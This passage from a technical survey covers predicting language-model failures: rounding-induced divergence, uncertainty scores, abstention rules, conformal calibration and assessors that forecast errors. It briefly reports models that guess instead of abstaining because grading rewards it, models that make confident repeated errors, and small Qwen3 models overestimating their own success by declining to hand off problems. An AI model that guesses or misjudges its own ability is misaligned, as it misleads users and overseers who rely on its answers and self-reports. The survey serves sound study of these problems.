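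This comparison makes the gap look more useful for prediction than it is. It compares the gap at the exact step where one answer diverged with the gap at a single step in an answer that did not diverge. The second answer may contain near-ties at other steps that rounding happened not to flip.

Chu and colleagues used the gap to decide, token by token, which choices to recompute with a fixed order of operations. In Llama 3.1 8B, rounding flipped only 0.48% of tokens. To make every test answer match the reference, the software had to check all tokens with a gap below 4, or 19% of the total, so only about one check in 39 was needed. Checking just the 4% of tokens with a gap below 0.5 made 97.5% of the answers match.

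The software worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. It had to check half of the model's tokens, and 2.5% of the answers still diverged when it checked every token with a gap below 8. A gap of 8 means that the leading token is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up, so near-ties cannot explain all of this model's flips. Chu and colleagues call a small gap "a risk signal rather than an oracle".

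The existing fixes make answers repeatable but take more time or memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking only tokens with narrow gaps added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token. Chu and colleagues chose the gap threshold on the same problems they report, so it could miss flips on new inputs. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores a model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32, but in Chu and colleagues' tests it took about four and a half times as long as ordinary BF16.

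Du and colleagues recompute only the last step of the network, and only when the gap is below 0.001. This raised the share of identical TinyLlama answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* instead explores training the model further so that its top two tokens are less often close.

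### What a tester can use

The idea of chaos does not yet help a tester choose which inputs to examine. A single exponent for the whole model would not distinguish between inputs, and there is no reliable way to measure one for each input. The number of tokens before the first difference is easy to measure, but it depends on the hardware and number format as well as the input. Knowing only that a long answer diverges somewhere is not very informative when over 90% of them do.

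Narrow gaps are also too common to distinguish one input from another. If 4% of tokens have a gap below 0.5, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a 200-token answer contains about eight such tokens. A detector that flagged every input whose answer contained one would flag nearly every input with a long answer.

Many differences in the text also leave the outcome unchanged. Only 26% of the programs Qwen2.5-3B wrote in BF16 and FP16 were identical, but they gave the same test result on 98% of the problems. On school mathematics, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong on 19 of 100 problems, although its overall accuracy was almost the same in both formats (27% and 28%). For Llama 3.2 3B, this happened on only 2% of problems. A tester therefore has to compare outcomes on the task in question as well as texts.

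The evidence against steady growth means that more precise arithmetic makes a model's answers more reproducible. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups, the DeepSeek model's greedy accuracy on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. A tester who compares greedy answers to two wordings can use FP32 to avoid mistaking most hardware effects for effects of the wording.

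Repeatable arithmetic can also hide a fragile input. If two tokens are nearly tied and lead to different outcomes, a fully deterministic system picks the same one every time, so repeating the request no longer reveals the other outcome. A small change to the wording could still make the system pick the other token. The tester can check for this by forcing each token in turn and sampling continuations from both, as in the search for forking tokens.

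## Uncertainty scores and the decision to abstain

A near-tie between two tokens shows only that one step of an answer could have gone differently. To decide whether to show a user an answer, a developer needs to estimate how likely the whole answer is to be wrong. An *uncertainty score* is a number meant to be higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong. A system can use it to decide when to *abstain*, which means declining to answer an input or passing it to a person or another system.

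The uncertainty scores used to decide when a model should abstain only partly identify the inputs on which its behaviour is hard to predict. A model can behave predictably even when it is uncertain about an answer, and it can change a confident answer when the user rewords the question.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

Research on uncertainty scores applies the terms *epistemic* and *aleatoric* to a model's own predictions, though they can also describe a forecaster's uncertainty about the model. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a well-informed model would put nearly all its probability on "Sweden". A model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks knowledge, so its uncertainty is epistemic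 and better training could remove it. After "Vänern is", even a perfect model would have aleatoric uncertainty, because many continuations are natural and it would spread its probability over them.

Token probabilities alone do not show whether a model's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore ran a small model and a much larger one on the same text. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Small classifiers trained on the small model's activations predicted when the large model would be confident, with an AUROC above 0.9. The labels are imperfect because the large model has gaps in its knowledge too, and a gap that both models share looks like aleatoric uncertainty.

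*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this two-way split too crude for language models. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty that call for different responses. If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should abstain or look the answer up. If the question has several right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal, the model can give one. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means.

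Uncertainty scores tend to be too high for questions with several right answers. If a question asks for a desert animal, a model that gives eight correct answers equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits, the same as a model that gives eight wrong answers equal probability. The scores tend to be too low for ambiguous questions. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested almost never asked for clarification. They usually answered one reading of the question with apparent confidence, so their scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

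Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as unpredictability. When a model is asked to name a desert animal, a forecaster can't tell which one it will name but can be sure that the answer will be right. An ambiguous question has no single right answer, but a model that always interprets it the same way is easy to predict. A model that lacks a fact may also make the same mistake every time.

Uncertainty scores can predict errors better when combined with a measure of the question's ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found this improvement for every model and dataset it tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. However, its predictors must be trained on questions already labelled for ambiguity.

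### How the scores work

The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a four-token answer scores 0.66. Because length alone lowers the score, developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Both versions mix uncertainty about the answer's content with uncertainty about its wording.

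A second method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *self-verification*, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests this method in detail. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests, asking the model to state its confidence worked much better with a stronger model. On their scale, 0 means no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting them in the ideal order. GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 on questions with one right answer, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43.

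*Semantic entropy* is meant to ignore differences in wording. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups. Suppose that ten answers to "Which country is Vänern in?" are all worded differently, but eight mean Sweden and two mean Finland. The semantic entropy is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits. But the grouping can go wrong. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that clusters the answers by their embeddings, so the result depends on the embedding model.

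Of these scores, semantic entropy comes closest to measuring unpredictability directly. It estimates the entropy of the outcome distribution, where an outcome is the meaning of an answer. But if an outcome has a 5% probability, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time.

Most of these scores are available only after the model has answered. Token probability needs one finished answer, and self-verification needs an answer and a second call to the model. Semantic entropy needs several answers, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses ten per question. A system can still withhold the answer from the user, but it has already used the compute to generate it. Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because the probabilities of the options A, B, C and D are available as soon as the model has read the question.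 A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence before it attempts the task.

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. Every score did worse when the questions had several right answers or when half of the questions were ambiguous.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Half of the questions ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
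| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Semantic entropy barely outperformed token probability, although it takes many times as much computation. The answers in this test were short facts, which leave little room for differences in wording. None of the five models was a reasoning model, so the ranking may differ for models that reason at length before answering.

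### Confident and consistently wrong

If all ten sampled answers contain the same mistake, the semantic entropy is zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes semantic entropy as a way to detect only *confabulations*, which are false answers that the model invents arbitrarily and that change from one sample to the next.

A model can make confident errors even on questions it knows how to answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two collections of factual questions. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time under a direct prompt, then asked it the same questions in other, harmless settings and recorded the wrong answers.

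High-certainty errors of this kind made up 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model and setting (apparently as a share of the errors on questions that the model could answer). They were more consistent across prompts than other errors. To check that the models did contain the right answers, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' activations to steer them towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that a model had answered correctly before, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly.

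An abstention rule based on certainty lets confident errors through, and repeating or rewording the question often gives the same wrong answer. In one sense, these errors are among the easiest to predict, because a single test run exposes them if the developer has the correct answer. They are harder to predict after release, when users ask questions that nobody has checked.

A model can also be confident about each wording of a question but give different answers to different wordings. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a measure for this case:

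sensitivity − λ × entropy,

where sensitivity is the average difference between the outcome distributions for the original input and its rewordings, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. Take again a request that a model refuses 98% of the time in one wording and 2% in another. The distributions differ by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the entropy of each is only 0.10 in the natural units that Hiremath and Hiremath use. With λ = 1, the measure is 0.86. For a request that the model refuses half the time in every wording, it is −0.69. The first request is the more dangerous one for a developer who relies on uncertainty scores, because no score based on a single wording would flag it. The choice of λ is arbitrary, however, since the two quantities have different units.

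Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because of how developers train and grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the main benchmarks' scoring so that it no longer penalises expressions of uncertainty.

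### When abstaining is worth it

The standard rule for abstaining goes back to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.2 for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer. The expected penalty for answering equals the chance of error, so the system should answer only when that chance is below 0.2. At a 15% chance of error, answering is the better choice because its expected penalty is 0.15. At 30%, abstaining reduces the expected penalty from 0.3 to 0.2.

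In general, a system should abstain when the chance of an error exceeds the harm of abstaining divided by the harm of an error. If giving harmful help is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the system should answer only when the chance of harmful help is below 1%. Few scores can reliably distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so the rule is hardest to apply when errors are most serious.

Chow's rule needs a calibrated score, whose stated probabilities match the actual error rates. If answers scored at a 15% chance of error are wrong 30% of the time, the system accepts them with an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.2. To measure calibration error, researchers often sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If half the answers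 have a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half have 60% and 50%, the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

A well-calibrated score is not necessarily useful. A model that is wrong 20% of the time could give every answer a 20% chance of error and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help to choose which answers to withhold. A score can also rank answers well despite being badly calibrated, as Phalod found for self-verification in some tests. A developer who sets the threshold using labelled examples needs only a good ranking.

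*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that a model would get 20 of 100 inputs wrong, and the system rejects 30 inputs that include 15 of the errors. It answers 70 and gets 5 of them wrong, so

coverage = 70 / 100 = 0.70, and selective risk = 5 / 70 = 7.1%.

Rejecting 30 inputs at random would remove 6 errors on average and leave the risk at 20%. With Chow's costs, the 5 remaining errors cost 5 and the 30 abstentions cost 6, for a total of 11, compared with 20 for answering everything. Moving the threshold changes both numbers, and plotting them against each other gives a risk–coverage curve. (Accuracy-rejection curves show the same trade-off in terms of accuracy.)

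### Whether a model can check its own answers

Phalod compared self-verification with token probability on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. When it answered every question, its error rates were 40% on ARC-Challenge and 47% on TruthfulQA.

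| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge: AUROC | ARC-Challenge: risk at 50% coverage | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.555 | 36% | 0.593 | 39% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 12% | 0.667 | 35% |
| Total log probability | 0.753 | 15% | 0.742 | 26% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification cut the risk at half coverage to a third of the risk with average log probability. On TruthfulQA, it helped only slightly. Total log probability, which needs no second call to the model, did better than self-verification on TruthfulQA and nearly as well on ARC-Challenge. But it is also used to select the answers, so some of its advantage may come from better answers rather than a better ranking.

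For some smaller or differently trained models, self-verification did worse than chance. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.562 with the average log probability but 0.363 with self-verification, which means its wrong answers usually received higher confidence scores than its right ones. Rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.548 to 0.620.

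Phalod suggests that a model can notice a mistake in its reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement. This would fit the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found, but the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to establish that the suggestion is right. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may be better at checking themselves.

### Training a model to abstain

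A developer can also train the model to say that it doesn't know, instead of setting a threshold on a score. The two methods are hard to compare because the resulting models usually answer different shares of the questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain.

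In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the coverage of each trained model and set the threshold on the untrained one so that it answered the same share of questions. They also worked out where any difference in risk came from. If *r₀* is the original model's error rate and *c* the coverage, then

risk = r₀ / c − G − P × (1 − c) / c.

Here *G* is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *P* is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the original model got wrong. In the example with 100 inputs, *G* is 0 and *P* is 15/30, so the formula gives 0.286 − 0.214, or 7.1%, as before.

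TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, averaged a *P* of 84.3% across three models and three sets of factual questions. Thresholds on semantic entropy did about as well, at 84.6%, while thresholds on token probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's lower risk came almost entirely from *G*, which averaged 5 percentage points. Training had made the models better at answering questions, but no better than semantic entropy at choosing which ones to decline.

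Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and set a threshold afterwards. The table compares three abstention training methods by average risk at equal coverage. The last column uses a probe on the model's activations instead of semantic entropy.

| Training method | Risk of the trained model | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then threshold | Accuracy training, then probe |
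|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model already beat two of the three training methods. Against TruthRL, combining accuracy training with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Nearly all of this advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model in the test. On the other two models, the combination was 0.3 points worse on average.

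Thresholds are also easier to adjust than models trained to abstain, because moving a threshold takes no training. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the developer chooses the reward for abstaining. By Chow's reasoning, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25% if that reward is −0.5, and 75% if it is 0.5. Retraining with these different rewards should therefore change coverage a great deal, but in eight of nine cases coverage moved by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer questions when the reward for abstaining was lower, though it should have answered more. A developer may have no reliable way to change such a model's coverage.

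### Conformal calibration

A threshold that gives an error rate of 5% on one set of test questions may do so partly by luck. *Conformal* methods account for this and give a guarantee for new inputs. In its original form, conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A developer takes 99 questions with known answers and scores how badly each right answer fits the model's predictions, with lower scores for a better fit. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores. The score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer.

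This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions, including the new one, is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. The model does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model will need larger sets.

Dong and Shinnou use a related method to set an abstention threshold. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence. The developer runs the model on 1,000 questions with known answers, the *calibration set*, and records each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is right. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and computes an upper bound, the highest true error rate compatible with these counts at 95% confidence. They then pick the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping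 this bound at or below 5%.

| Answers accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound for a single threshold | Upper bound when testing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

In this invented example, all three measured error rates are below 5%. Testing three thresholds gives three chances for one to pass by luck, so the strict version of the method divides the permitted 5% risk of a wrong guarantee among them. The developer then has to choose the threshold that accepts 400 answers instead of the one that accepts 600.

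With a probability of at least 95%, either the method finds no acceptable threshold or the true error rate among accepted answers is at most 5%. Dong and Shinnou prove this guarantee for the strict version of the method. Their experiments leave out the correction for testing many thresholds, and their software keeps searching after a threshold fails, so the proof does not strictly cover their results.

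On TriviaQA, with the error rate limited to 5%, Qwen2.5 14B answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% when it answered everything. For Vicuna 7B, an older model, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna 13B had an acceptable threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those the average error rate on new questions was 5.5%, above the limit. When thresholds pass only rarely, those that do have probably passed by chance. This result doesn't violate the guarantee, because the 86 splits without a threshold count as successes.

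The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it at least 0.6 similar to the reference answer. A wrong answer that resembled the reference closely enough would count as right, so the guarantee would not cover it.

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3 4B on ARC-Challenge with a 10% limit on the error rate. When they added an instruction to reason step by step but kept the threshold, the error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold using examples with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. A more formal phrasing of the prompt had little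 effect. A developer can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so each change to the model or its instructions requires recalibration.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. A system that gives 1,000 answers with a limit of 5% can make 50 errors, and all 50 may fall within one cluster of 60 similar inputs, where the system would be wrong 83% of the time. This matters for finding unpredictable inputs because they tend to cluster, as the unstable copyright requests did in Larsen's tests.

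When errors are concentrated in certain inputs, the average error rate also depends on how common those inputs are. Salem and colleagues sorted the ARC-Challenge questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty. They set one threshold using equal shares of the three groups and tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3 4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. With a separate threshold for each group, these figures fell to 0%, 0% and 11%.

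Sorting by the model's own uncertainty might have exaggerated the effect, since that uncertainty also determined which questions the model answered. The team therefore repeated the test, using a different model's uncertainty to form the groups. A single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds need a further correction if the guarantee has to hold for all groups at once. With five groups, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one guarantee fails can be as high as 25%. Salem and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups, so each gets 1%. They also arrange the groups in a hierarchy, from all questions down to subject and difficulty, and calibrate each wider group only on the questions that its subgroups leave unanswered.

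With this method, neither Qwen3 nor Llama exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials on the ordinary mix of questions. With a single threshold, Qwen3 had exceeded it in 11% of trials and Llama in 9%, more than the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set, but a valid bound already accounts for its size. A likelier explanation is that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the choice, and that the error rates measured on the test questions were noisy.

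With this protection, Qwen3 answered 48% of the questions instead of 85%, and Llama 48% instead of 70%. The error rates fell to about 2%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed. Gemma, whose uncertainty scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, answered only 8%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, some models abstained on almost every question.

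Small groups are the hardest to protect. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a group needs at least 59 accepted calibration answers with no errors. If five groups equally divide the 5% chance of a wrong certification, each needs at least 90. When a group has too little data, or its own threshold rejects an input, Salem and colleagues' system tries the threshold of the wider group. The guarantee then covers only the average error rate over that wider group's remaining questions, so errors can again concentrate in a small part of it.

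The developer also has to define the groups before calibrating. If nobody has noticed that the 60 inputs in the example belong together, they don't get their own threshold, and the overall error rate doesn't reveal the problem.

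## Predicting failures from the text of the input

A predictor trained on a model's past results might find, from the text alone, groups of failing inputs that nobody has noticed. A system could then reject similar inputs before running the model on them. The predictor can be an assessor trained for the purpose, a person, another language model, or the model itself when asked for a forecast.

### The case for predictable systems

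Zhou and colleagues, who set out "Predictable AI" as a field of research, argue that developers should put predictability ahead of average performance. If users know where a system fails, they can avoid using it there. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so a person can take over after dark. They consider it safer than the other, which does better overall but fails in no clear pattern, so the driver never knows when to take over.

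The strength of this argument depends on how bad it is to hand over control, compared with a failure. Suppose that out of 100 journeys, the first system would fail on all 40 at night and the second would fail on 10 at unpredictable times. If using a human driver for one journey is *c* times as bad as a failure, handing over the first system's 40 night journeys is as bad as 40*c* failures, while the second system has 10 failures. The weaker system is therefore better only if *c* is below 0.25. That is likely when failures kill people, but less likely when they only waste a few minutes.

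Simpler systems do not necessarily have more predictable failures. A program that sends every customer complaint to the same department is very simple, but predicting which complaints it will misdirect requires working out where each one belongs, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

Zhou and colleagues also describe an early success for assessors. An assessor used features of the task and the model to forecast whether each of four versions of GPT-3 would correctly convert messy data into a standard format. Rejecting every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55% on all tasks to 69% on the remaining ones, so nearly a third of these answers were still wrong.

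### How many inputs an assessor can accept

*PredictaBoard* tests assessors on 41 language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the models' results on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, and split them at random into sets for training, validation and testing. They used 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as unfamiliar material.

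Each assessor converts a question into an embedding and passes it to a simple classifier trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Combining four types of embedding with three classifiers gave 12 assessors for each model, and 492 model-assessor pairs in total. The benchmark's rules also allow assessors that use a model's activations, but not ones that use its answers.

To score a pair, the researchers rank the questions by their forecast chance of success and reject them one by one, starting with the lowest. The *accuracy-rejection curve* shows the model's accuracy on the remaining questions as more are rejected. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions the system can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen tolerance. This is the coverage at a fixed selective risk.

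Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets the fifth, eighth and tenth in the assessor's ranking wrong. Accepting the top seven gives one error, a rate of 14%, while accepting the top eight gives two, a rate of 25%. The region at a 20% tolerance is 70% of the questions. At a tolerance of 10% or 5% it is only 40%, because accepting the fifth question raises the error rate above 10%.

The table shows the largest regions in the experiment and, for comparison, the largest that the paper lists for one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

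| Error tolerance | Best pair, MMLU-Pro | Best pair, BIG-Bench Hard | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 70B, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 49% | 23% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The figure of 85% is due more to the model than to the assessor. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro all used GPT-4o, whose most accurate version gets 75% of the questions right, so an assessor has to raise accuracy by only five percentage points to reach 80%. With that version, the best assessor accepted 81 questions out of 100 and rejected 19. At 80% accuracy on the accepted questions, the model would have got about 9 of the rejected questions wrong and 10 right. A model that is right more than 80% of the time would meet this tolerance without any assessor.

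At stricter tolerances the region almost disappears. Even these figures are optimistic, because Pacchiardi and colleagues chose each threshold using the same test questions on which they measured the region, and the table shows the best of hundreds of pairs. A developer who fixed a threshold beforehand could probably accept fewer questions. The AUROC scores were also low, close to 0.5 for most assessors and about 0.7 for the best.

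The best pairs for the two sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the researchers had no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o. The Llama figures are comparable, and at a 20% tolerance the region still shrank by about half. Part of this reduction may come from a difference in the model's accuracy on the two tests rather than from worse forecasts.

The researchers also read the questions on which the leading assessor was most wrong about GPT-4o. The questions GPT-4o failed despite a confident forecast of success were short and often looked straightforward. Those it answered correctly despite a forecast of failure were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. The assessor seems to have relied partly on length and subject, which would make it useful for identifying hard kinds of question but not for predicting a surprising failure on an easy question.

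### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that relies on the vocabulary of its training questions may predict poorly when the subject changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by some of the same researchers, replaces the text of each question with ratings of what the question requires. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to pick out relevant information. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. An Olympiad proof gets a much higher rating for quantitative reasoning than a basic sum does. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

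The method, called ADeLe, trains an assessor on these 19 numbers and a model's past results. The team tested it on 15 models and compared it with two assessors that read the text: a Llama model trained to forecast success and a classifier using averaged word embeddings. The table shows the average AUROC across models, giving more weight to more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
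|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama model did equally well. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better, while word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Forecasts based on the ratings also stayed well calibrated there, with an average calibration error of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model. The ratings may have done better because a rating of what a question requires means the same thing across benchmarks.

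These scores are not directly comparable with *PredictaBoard*'s. The 20 benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, so an assessor can get a high AUROC partly by distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. *PredictaBoard*'s assessors, by contrast, had to rank questions within a single test.

The results for reasoning models are also weaker. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. If that is right, the ratings will have to be based on harder questions every time models improve.

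Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after *Nature* published the work, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 version of the paper, these two models have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, so the summary may be calling an AUROC an accuracy. The difference matters because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

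### How surprising the model finds the input

A model may also fail because it misreads a phrase, which a difficulty rating may not show. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) look for signs of misreading in the probabilities that a model gives to the words of the input. A language model computes these for the user's text as well as for its own.

The basic measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

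surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding text).

If the model gives "beans" a probability of 1/2 after "spill the", the surprisal is 1 bit. If it gives "soup" a probability of 1/32, the surprisal is 5 bits. Mi and colleagues also compute the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, a score that combines surprisal with a penalty for spreading probability over many tokens, and a measure of how much each token helps predict the next one. A small classifier then estimates the chance of an error from the averages and peaks of these measures.

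The tests used five datasets in which a model has to interpret idioms, metaphors or metonymy, such as "Washington" used to mean the US government. Simpler measures, such as the average log probability of the input, often failed to detect any errors by the larger models. The new features improved detection on every dataset and for every family of models, and the gains were especially clear for the smallest models.

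Measuring surprisal within the difficult phrase and around its edges helped predict failures in larger models. An idiom usually becomes more predictable once it has begun, so a late rise in surprisal may indicate that the model has not recognised it. The datasets mark where each difficult phrase starts and ends, but ordinary user requests do not, so a developer would have to find the phrases first or use only the features that cover the whole sentence.

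The method also needs the model's token probabilities for the input. Mi and colleagues describe it as suitable for models available only through an online service, but the service must return these probabilities. The entropy measure requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the user wrote. The model must process the input, but not write an answer, before the classifier can make a forecast.

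### People's forecasts

People are not good at forecasting where a model will fail, even though they have seen many questions and know what makes them hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that people did only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance in a 2024 online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They also cite a 2024 study by Vafa and others, in which people overestimated how well a model would do after seeing some of its earlier answers, particularly with larger models and high stakes.

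Zhou and colleagues describe more detailed experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which suggest a reason. Participants judged an AI system as they would judge a person. A single mistake on a question they considered easy made them distrust it, and a single success on a hard one made them trust it too much. They then tended to give the system either every task or none.

The *Brier score* measures the quality of their forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The participants averaged about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time would score exactly 0.25, so on average their forecasts were no better than that.

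Human judgements can still be useful data for an assessor. In an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues summarise, models failed more often on questions that people rated as harder, although people did not use difficulty well when deciding which answers to reject. In software work, an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as the time a human expert needs for the task increases. A developer can therefore ask experts how long a task would take and use a formula to forecast the agent's chance of success from their answer.

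All this evidence comes from older models. People may since have learned more about where AI systems fail, but the systems have changed too, and knowledge of an old model's weaknesses may mislead someone using a new one.

### The model's own forecasts

An alternative is to ask the model whether it will succeed. Models that haven't been trained to predict this do it poorly, even though they have the knowledge that will determine the outcome. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, asked models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, chose to solve all 722 problems in a Python programming test, but solved only 56% and 68% of them on a single attempt.

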